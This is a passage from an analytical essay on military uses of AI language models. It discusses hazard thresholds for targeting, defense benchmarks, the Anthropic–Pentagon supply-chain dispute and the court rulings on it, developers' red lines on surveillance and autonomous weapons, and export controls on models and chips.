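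A hazard threshold for planning would have to specify the attackers' training, their intelligence and weapons, the operation they are planning, and the time and staff it would take without the model. For example, a model might reach the threshold if it lets 20 ordinary officers, using only commercial satellite images, plan in one day a campaign that would otherwise need 200 officers. The threshold would also have to specify whether an effective but unlawful plan counts as a success. It should count for hostile users, who may not care about the law.

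An army could copy most of this threshold into a product specification. OpenAI might reasonably reply that planning doesn't belong in its Preparedness Framework, because the framework covers only harms that existing tools could not cause in the same way, and armies have planned mass bombing for a century. But that argument conflicts with how officials describe the product. Stanley called Maven's single system for finding and striking targets "revolutionary", and if that is true, existing tools could not do the same thing.

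### One set of results for sales and for risk

The test datasets, performance briefings and risk forecasts in the 2025 contracts could carry planning results to both the people who buy models and the people who assess their risks. Under the information-sharing clause, which The Intercept quotes, the Pentagon's briefings on missions and threats are meant "to inform development / release of technologies".

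The forecasts are supposed to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise" from upcoming models. Google also agreed to brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics.

For example, the Pentagon might give a developer 500 test problems in which a military staff has to rank targets. The developer runs its next model on them and reports a score of 90%, up from 70%. The same score is a reason to buy the model when it appears in a performance briefing and a warning about what a rival army could do with a similar model when it appears in a risk forecast. The developer could also use the score when deciding on a public release, since the clause mentions release as well as development.

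Using the same results to inform customers and assess safety has advantages. Military problems are more relevant than general exams, and a developer that has reported a 90% score to its customer can't easily tell its safety team that the model is bad at targeting. But a developer that holds the test problems can train on them, which raises the score more than the skill. It also decides how to present the score to each audience. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that developers' risk forecasts so far offer little evidence and tend to emphasize risks that serve their own interests, such as an AI arms race.

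The Pentagon could limit both problems by keeping some test items secret and sending the same results to its buyers and to an independent assessor. The published passages don't require either step. They describe what the Pentagon may share and what the developers should provide, but they don't prove that anyone has used a defense benchmark in a safety assessment.

### Skill that works and skill that fails

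So far, the warning sign has been a high score, because a skilled model could help a hostile user do harm. A low score is also a warning if an army relies on the model anyway, because the model could do harm by failing an approved user. A developer has to assess these two risks separately.

| | Hostile use | Failure in approved use |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | An enemy or terrorist group | The developer's own customer |
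| Who suffers it | The group's chosen victims | Civilians and the customer's own troops |
| What to measure | How much better the attacker does with the model | How often wrong advice leads to a wrong action |
| Effect of a more accurate model | More danger | Fewer errors per decision |
| Main remedies | Limits on access, refusals, security | Testing, human checks, limits on use |

Safeguards against hostile use do little about failure, since vetting a user won't correct a wrong coordinate.

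Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, because it may lead a staff to use the model more. The number of mistaken strikes is the number of proposed strikes, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those that reviewers miss. If language models make targeting five times faster, and a commander uses all the extra speed to strike more targets, the share of wrong proposals has to fall by 80% to keep the number of mistaken strikes constant, assuming reviewers still miss the same share of them.

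Intelligence work can introduce errors that nobody notices later. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe how the Israeli military used commercial language models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. A mistranslated sentence can put a person on a target list, and the officer who reviews the list may see only the translation. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data without accounting for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

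### The case against general benchmarks

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers' tests cannot show that a model is fit for military use. They think that inferring from puzzles or broad exams that a model can help select targets is as unsound as certifying an aircraft with a general test for vehicles. Aviation regulators instead certify a particular design against requirements for how it will fly. The military needs to verify that the whole system meets its specification, and then validate that it does its job in actual use.

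WARBENCH partly answers this criticism because its tasks are military. But it tests models on their own, and Maven adds live data, other software and human reviewers, which could make the results better or worse.

Sample size is another obstacle. Safety engineers often set limits on how often a protective function may fail when needed. The least demanding of the standard levels that Khlaaf and Myers West cite allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the most demanding in 0.001% to 0.01%. If a model passed all 136 WARBENCH scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). Showing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

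Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that legislatures, courts and civil society should openly decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now do both jobs, and that the developers' safety frameworks often contain no comparable number.

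They go further and reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A model might repeat one error across hundreds of targets, where a large staff would make scattered mistakes. This is a good reason not to rely on an average alone, but a less convincing reason to ignore human performance altogether. If the realistic alternative to Maven is an exhausted staff with paper printouts, banning the software could also lead to civilian deaths, and only a comparison with that staff would show this.

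### Testing, legal review and human approval

A defender of the Pentagon can answer that the military does not rely on general exams alone when deciding whether to use a model in war. The department and its cloud providers run their own evaluations before they approve a new Claude model, and units practice with systems like Maven in large exercises. Khlaaf and Myers West list war games, simulation and live exercises among the proper methods of field testing, so both sides agree that models should be tested in exercises.

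Whether the Pentagon tests its AI enough is disputed. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing. The department also lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Good classified tests may exist, but outsiders cannot judge them.

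Legal review is another check. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to examine whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. However, a planning assistant may not count as a weapon, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves describe AI as a support function. Lawyers might then review the missile and the individual strike without ever reviewing the software that proposed the target.

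The law still binds the person who approves the strike. The US military has also set numerical limits on the civilian deaths it will risk without higher approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, according to research that Drinkall cites. This weakens the claim that technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable. But such limits are often classified, and researchers had to reconstruct this one from leaks and testimony, which is far from the open debate that Khlaaf and Myers West want.

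Human approval is the most important part of the reply because it applies to every strike. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's agreement with the Pentagon requires "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI says the agreement also bans using its models to direct autonomous weapons and rules out "high-stakes automated decisions". An attentive officer with access to the original evidence could catch most of the errors in the academic tests, since some, such as a proposal to bomb a hospital, are obvious.

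The protection from review depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 80 are unlawful. That 8% is roughly Claude's violation rate on WARBENCH, and it is probably too high for ordinary work because the researchers built legal problems into the scenarios. Reviewers would let 4 unlawful targets through if they caught 95% of them, and 24 if they caught 70%. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that armed forces may trade human consideration for speed as AI tools become routine.

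The pace in Iran doesn't prove that this happened. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's 1,000 targets weeks earlier, and it is unclear how many people reviewed them. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor, but it bases this on how easily users can check the software's labels and gives no measured error rate.

The military could measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many get through at different speeds. It could publish that rate and the lowest rate it will accept without revealing any targets, which would give Congress and the public specific figures to debate.

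## Drawing the line by task or purpose

Some rules separate acceptable military help from dangerous help by what the user does with the model. One such rule requires a person to approve every strike. Others separate defensive from offensive operations, conventional from mass-casualty weapons, foreign intelligence from domestic surveillance, and lawful from unlawful acts.

A developer that draws the line by task or purpose has to know whether the banned uses are more harmful than the permitted ones, whether it can tell them apart on a classified network, and whether they take different skills. If they take the same skills, a model that is good at the permitted task will be just as good at the banned one, and the line cannot lower the model's hazard rating.

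The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented attempt to hold lines of this kind, because two courts examined it.

### Two red lines and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These were its two red lines, meaning uses that a developer says it will not allow any customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates the dispute to the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

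Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two lines on different grounds. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation would imply that Claude was a danger to national security, even though invoking the Act would imply that it was essential.

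Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Late that day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, had told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract that "we are very close here".

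Anthropic's red lines restricted two uses of Claude's military capability, but the company was willing to sell that capability for most military work. Under its final position, officers could have used Claude to plan a campaign, identify targets and rank them, as long as people decided whether to strike. Central Command very probably did use it in Iran. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in one, he told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

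### Two courts, two statutes

Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that restored the earlier situation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute the Pentagon had used, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, did not apply to Anthropic.

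The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the Pentagon's second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It considered financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

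Katsas wrote the 2–1 decision of September 25 that upheld the designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority attributed the company's exclusion to the failed negotiations and found no causal connection to Anthropic's public statements. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same events. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

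Steptoe also reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. If this was the operation the executive questioned, the evidence is weak. Lin noted that the record does not explain the executive's concern, and that nobody disputes Amodei's assurance.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

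Both rulings stand, so Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation while the second remains in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

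The D.C. ruling makes red lines riskier for a supplier to hold, whatever its motives, though neither court had to decide whether the lines were sensible. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. That may overstate the danger, since the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, which also has red lines. But OpenAI's contractual limits follow existing law much more closely than Anthropic's did.

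### Human-approved and autonomous force

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also quotes part of the contract, which permits use "for all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

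That condition makes the clause narrower than the red line. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The table applies Anthropic's red lines and OpenAI's published contract language to four cases.

| Use | Anthropic's red lines | OpenAI's contract language |
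|---|---|---|
| A model ranks targets and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model directs an armed drone, and current policy requires human control | Banned | Banned |
| A model directs an armed drone, and current policy does not require human control | Banned | Not banned by this clause |
| Analysts deliberately track Americans in bulk with purchased location data | Banned | Banned since March 2, 2026 |

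OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon because it runs them only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. This rules out a drone that carries the model on board and works without a connection. But a model in a data center could still choose a target and send its coordinates to a drone, which could then strike without a person's approval.

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles that also cover its existing Pentagon work. In them, OpenAI rejects systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, area, duration and other constraints. Suppose an officer authorizes a group of drones to attack armored vehicles within a 20-kilometer square for two hours, and they destroy 15 under that single authorization.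 Anthropic would probably call that lethal autonomous warfare, while OpenAI's principles might permit it.

Autonomy is also an imperfect guide to harm. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can fire at incoming missiles automatically, which endangers few people on the open sea and may save a whole crew. But an officer who approves 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each and could approve many terrible mistakes. OpenAI's principles address this problem by requiring human judgment to be meaningful in practice. The best reason for a strict ban is that a fault in an autonomous system may repeat the same error many times before anyone can stop it.

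A developer cannot easily tell which side of this line a use falls on. The model may produce the same output, such as a set of coordinates, whether an officer reads it or a launcher receives it directly. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. OpenAI says that its cloud deployment lets it run classifiers to verify independently that its red lines are not crossed, and that engineers with security clearances will be involved. The engineers might learn how the Pentagon has connected the model to other systems, which a classifier could not detect from the text alone.

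The model needs the same skill with or without the approval step. If anything, the banned use requires more skill, because the model has to be reliable enough to work without a reviewer. Better performance will therefore weaken Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons and increase what a hostile army could do with the same model.

### Foreign intelligence and domestic surveillance

An analyst who reads 200 personal files a day would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years, to read a million. A model could summarize them all in a night and then pick out everyone who attended a certain protest. Lawmakers had less reason to forbid such a search when it needed hundreds of people, because the labor required already made it rare. Such surveillance may therefore be entirely legal, and this is the most persuasive part of Amodei's case.

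The contract language OpenAI published on February 28 barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. That left open whether the Pentagon could buy location records from a data broker and search them. On March 2, OpenAI announced new language that prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

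The amendment is an improvement, but it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. An agency that studies a foreigner's messages will also read what Americans wrote to that person. If it later searches those messages for an American's name, the two sides could disagree about whether the surveillance was deliberate.

They might also disagree about who is protected. The contract refers to "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Ohio would normally fall outside the clause. OpenAI's July principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the student. But the principles are OpenAI's own policy, and only the contract binds the Pentagon.

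Outsiders cannot check how these clauses fit with the rest of the contract. The Intercept (2026) criticized OpenAI and the Pentagon in March for withholding the document, and the copy released since then is heavily redacted.

The line between domestic and foreign surveillance addresses the danger that a government could use surveillance against the voters, journalists and judges who are supposed to hold it to account. People in other countries can't vote the American government out, although they may have more to fear from its missiles. The line isn't based on how much people suffer, since foreign surveillance can also do great harm, for example when it puts the wrong person on a target list.

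Even with full access to the prompts, a developer would find it hard to tell domestic surveillance from foreign intelligence. A phone number does not show its owner's nationality, and a spreadsheet of locations does not show whether an agency intercepted the data or bought it. Linking names, phones and movements takes the same skill in Tehran as in Chicago. The distinction also depends on the customer, because surveillance of Chicago is domestic for an American agency but foreign intelligence for a British one.

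### "All lawful purposes" and the Boeing comparison

The Pentagon prefers to draw the line at what the law allows. This has the advantage that elected legislators and courts set the law, and soldiers are already trained to follow it. It also excludes the worst acts, such as deliberately bombing a refugee camp.

Even a lawful, proportionate strike can kill civilians, so lawfulness does not show that a use does little harm. A developer is also badly placed to judge whether a strike is lawful, because that may depend on intelligence, orders and legal opinions that never appear in the prompt. Lawful and unlawful strikes require the same targeting skill. And every government can declare its own operations lawful under its own rules, so an assessor could not use lawfulness to show that a hostile state's use would be more dangerous than an ally's.

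Governments can also move the line by changing their rules. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they exist today, so use of its models must meet current standards even if the government loosens them later. The published text does date its reference to Directive 3000.09 (January 25, 2023), but the clause on human control refers to what law, regulation or department policy "requires" without giving a date. OpenAI's reading may well be right, but a government lawyer could argue that the clause refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

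OpenAI also says that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, an explicit ban would not prevent any lawful Pentagon operation, but it would take away the Pentagon's right to decide for itself what counts as such surveillance. That right was a large part of the dispute.

Hegseth has likened Anthropic's demands to Boeing selling the military aircraft and then telling it whom it may shoot. The comparison rests on an argument about democratic authority, which is that voters choose the president and Congress, who control the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, military policy would depend on a patchwork of private contracts, and a commander might discover in the middle of an operation that the software's terms forbade the next step. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*,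 makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objecting to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the democratic process should settle many of the most consequential questions and that companies should inform those decisions, "not make them alone". OpenAI supports legislation on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, which would let elected legislators set at least some of the red lines.

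The usual answer to Hegseth is that a supplier may decline to sell for a particular use. Authority over the army does not include authority over what every company must make for it. Thayer himself accepts that a company may turn down government business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. If a company refuses, the government can buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask Congress to change the law. In this case it had many alternatives, and by May it had signed agreements with eight other companies.

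This answer would be weaker if there were only one capable supplier, or if all of them refused the same uses, because private decisions would then limit what an elected government could do. OpenAI says that several other developers generally share its red lines, so the second case is possible. The government could respond by using the Defense Production Act, which would at least rest on a democratic decision because Congress passed the Act. Designating a company a security risk is very different, since it also discourages other customers from dealing with that company.

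Anthropic may have made the "veto" charge more plausible by trying to be flexible. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. A commander can plan around a fixed ban, but having to phone the supplier during an operation gives the supplier a say in it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

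Hegseth's comparison with Boeing also fails in one respect. Aircraft manufacturers set operating limits, such as a maximum speed, without choosing pilots' targets. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a similar warning that Claude was not reliable enough for the job. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly political, so the comparison is fairer in that case.

The government's lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. If that is true, a developer's knowledge of where its model fails is more valuable than Boeing's knowledge of its products, and the Pentagon has more reason to listen when the developer says the model isn't ready.

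### Weapons bans and their exceptions

Developers also draw lines by task in their usage policies for the public. The table below compares these policies with what the companies allow governments to do.

| Company | Public policy | Treatment of government customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The September 2025 policy bans designing or producing weapons | It may adapt its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal authority |
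| OpenAI | The October 2025 policy bans developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones | National security work needs its approval; the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, within the contract's limits |
| Google | The December 2024 policy bans help with violent extremism and tracking people without consent | It may make exceptions where public benefits outweigh harms; its May 2026 Pentagon agreement permits "lawful operational use" |

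Google's 2018 AI principles had also ruled out work on weapons, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2025.

OpenAI's public policy prohibits help with conventional weapons, but its Pentagon contract permits lawful military work of the same kind. In practice, a public ban with a government exception draws the line by who the user is, even though the policy describes a task.

A ban on help with mass-casualty weapons is more consistent. Developers can apply it to nearly everyone, because no published Pentagon contract calls for help making biological or chemical weapons. The skills involved also overlap less with other military work than in the other cases. A model can be excellent at ranking targets but have little ability to help someone grow viruses, and a developer can train it to refuse one kind of request without affecting the other. The topic is usually visible in the request,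 so a filter doesn't need information about who is asking or why. On a classified network, this works only if the developer's safeguards come with the model. In Claude Gov, the ban would have to rely on trained refusals.

Whether this line matches the level of harm depends on how much weight an assessor gives to rare disasters. Suppose one model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 50,000 people, or 50 expected deaths a year. Suppose another helps an army carry out 2,000 more conventional strikes a year, each killing one civilian on average, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. The second model causes 40 times as many expected deaths. But a single attack that kills 50,000 people can overwhelm hospitals and governments, and if it starts an epidemic, the disease may spread well beyond the target. These are good reasons to treat the first model as a special danger, even though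 the second is also dangerous.

The line is also less clear within the dangerous fields. OpenAI offers its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected American and allied partners for biodefense, but someone who understands how to stop a pathogen often understands how it spreads. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, so applying it also requires judging the holder's purpose. Nuclear weapons pose a different problem, because the United States holds them lawfully and "all lawful purposes" does not by itself exclude planning for their use.

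A ban on mass-casualty weapons therefore gives developers a workable rule for the public, but it does little to resolve the conflict over military sales. It mostly excludes skills that defense customers are not known to be buying, and it permits planning, targeting and most cyber work.

### Defense, offense and the Wassenaar controls

OpenAI's July principles reject a fixed line between offense and defense because the same capability or operation can be either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. An air-defense system can protect a city or an invading army. In cyber work, a developer often cannot tell whether a request for an exploit came from a defender or an attacker.

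Governments have already tried to regulate this area by defining what a tool does. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among states to coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members, then 41 states, added "intrusion software" to the controlled items after reports that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments.

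The definition of intrusion software covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it ran instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and programs specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Technology here includes technical knowledge, such as instructions.

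Security researchers complained that the control covered their ordinary work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone may write a small exploit to prove it and explain to the manufacturer in another country how it works. This explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need an export license to report the flaw, and a delay would leave users exposed for longer. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, many of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. That year HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications, although such contests help manufacturers find and repair flaws.

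In December 2017 the members narrowed the control. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded programs that do nothing except install updates the owner has authorized.

The exemptions solved much of the researchers' problem without changing the technical definition of intrusion software. The same explanation of a phone exploit can require a license when a company sells it to a foreign spy agency and be exempt when a researcher sends it to the phone's manufacturer. The original control described the hazard fairly well, because the explanation could help someone break into a phone in either case, but it didn't distinguish harmful transfers from harmless ones, and no better description of the software could have done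 so.

The members' exemption for vulnerability disclosure depends on who receives the information as well as on the exporter's purpose. They defined disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting or communicating it to the people or organizations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, for the purpose of resolving it. The recipient is the easiest part for officials to check, because they can't inspect a researcher's intentions but can usually find out, for example, whether the recipient makes the phone that has the flaw.

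## Drawing the line by who the user is

A developer could base its whole policy on checking who receives a model. It would give each model one hazard rating, then decide customer by customer who may use it. It could then make a different decision about access to Astra for a navy, a bank and an unvetted member of the public.

Drawing the line by user is the strongest candidate for a coherent rule. A line drawn by task fails when the banned task takes the same skill as the permitted one, but a line drawn by user doesn't require the skills to differ. The developer can admit that the model it sells to an allied army would be dangerous if others had it, because its case for safety depends on who the customers are, and vetting them reduces the number of attempts at hostile use. But the developer has to know who its users are, keep the model from reaching anyone else, and remain right about those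 users for as long as the model is useful.

### How arms export control separates the item from the buyer

Governments have run this kind of system for decades. The United States keeps two main lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers military items, from firearms to warships, in 21 categories. The Commerce Control List covers dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that list under the Export Administration Regulations.

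Suppose an American company wants to sell thermal cameras abroad.

1. The company classifies the camera by what it is and what it can do, such as how many images it takes per second and whether it is built into a weapon sight. The classification determines which list applies and how strict the controls are. The buyer plays no part yet.
2. It checks the destination, because the same camera may need a license for one country and not for another.
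3. It checks the end user against government lists of restricted companies, people and military bodies.
4. It checks the end use. Even an item that normally needs no license may need one if the exporter knows it is going into a missile program.
5. If the government grants a license, it can attach conditions. The buyer of a munitions item generally may not resell it, move it to another country or put it to a new use without American permission, and embassy staff sometimes visit to check.

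The first step corresponds to a hazard rating and the rest to a release decision. The separation is imperfect, since an item's place on the Munitions List also depends on whether the maker designed it specially for military use. Still, a missile's classification doesn't change when the buyer is Canada.

The munitions rules also control technical assistance. An American who trains foreign troops, or helps a foreign customer design, repair or operate an item on the list, is supplying a "defense service" and usually needs approval, even if no hardware is exported. This matters for AI companies whose engineers work inside a customer's organization. The Anthropic engineers reportedly working at the NSA are helping an American agency, so these rules don't block their work. If they helped a foreign air force improve its missiles, they could need approval for the advice alone, even if the model they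 used was an ordinary commercial product.

Close allies get easier terms. Canadian buyers can receive many unclassified munitions items without a license. Since 2024, approved companies and agencies in Australia and Britain have had a similar exemption, which excludes a list of the most sensitive technologies. Items exported under these exemptions are still classified as munitions.

### What the rules cover in an AI model

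In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this scheme to AI models. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to keep the most advanced AI out of adversaries' hands while sharing its benefits with partner countries. The rule created a classification for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting them to any country would require a license unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for all others, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris would not have received the presumption of approval, because BIS also considered where the ultimate parent had its headquarters.

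The classification excluded published weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it also excluded closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful published one. Whether American companies had to license a closed model would therefore have depended partly on what other developers had published.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The formal rescission took effect only on November 19, 2026, and removed the classification for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

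In the meantime the government had found another way to control a model. The order of June 12, 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company at once, without a public rulemaking. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that such an order could control:

- The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mainly affect the company's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
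- Some outputs might count as controlled technology, for instance information necessary to develop tools for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model is what the order appeared to cover. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to a model counts as an export. The rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and someone who types a prompt never sees the weights. The government could answer that a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that people can laboriously reconstruct a program's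 source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a release. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted nearly every foreigner in the world.

On June 26 the government switched to a list of users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement for named "trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. For those four days, Mythos 5 was under almost exactly the arrangement a user-based line calls for, with one restricted model and an annex of organizations that could have it.

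But the list of names did not state a rule, so another developer could not have worked out from it which of its own customers would qualify. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the original letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

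The rules for computing hardware now go further than those for models. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides companies headquartered in China, Macau or about two dozen other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its operator needs permission. The exporter must also collect evidence of how the data center checks its customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service was outside its rules.

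The rule also comes close to covering hosted models. Holland & Knight notes that the rule's preamble extends the license requirement to cases where a data center's customer supplies advanced models to a Chinese company. But the license is still for the chips, and no published rule classifies a model by its capabilities and then requires a review of each user. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, partly because existing law did not seem to cover it.

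### How a model differs from a missile

An inspector can count missiles in a bunker and check their serial numbers against the license. Model weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell how many others exist.

Models also change after someone has classified them. The June letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic has released versions 5.1 and 5.2 since then. A customer who holds the weights can train the model further without telling anyone. An official might approve a weak targeting assistant in June, and by September the customer could have a strong one under the same license. The government could require a new rating whenever a model's test scores rise by a set amount, but it would then have to rate some models several times a year.

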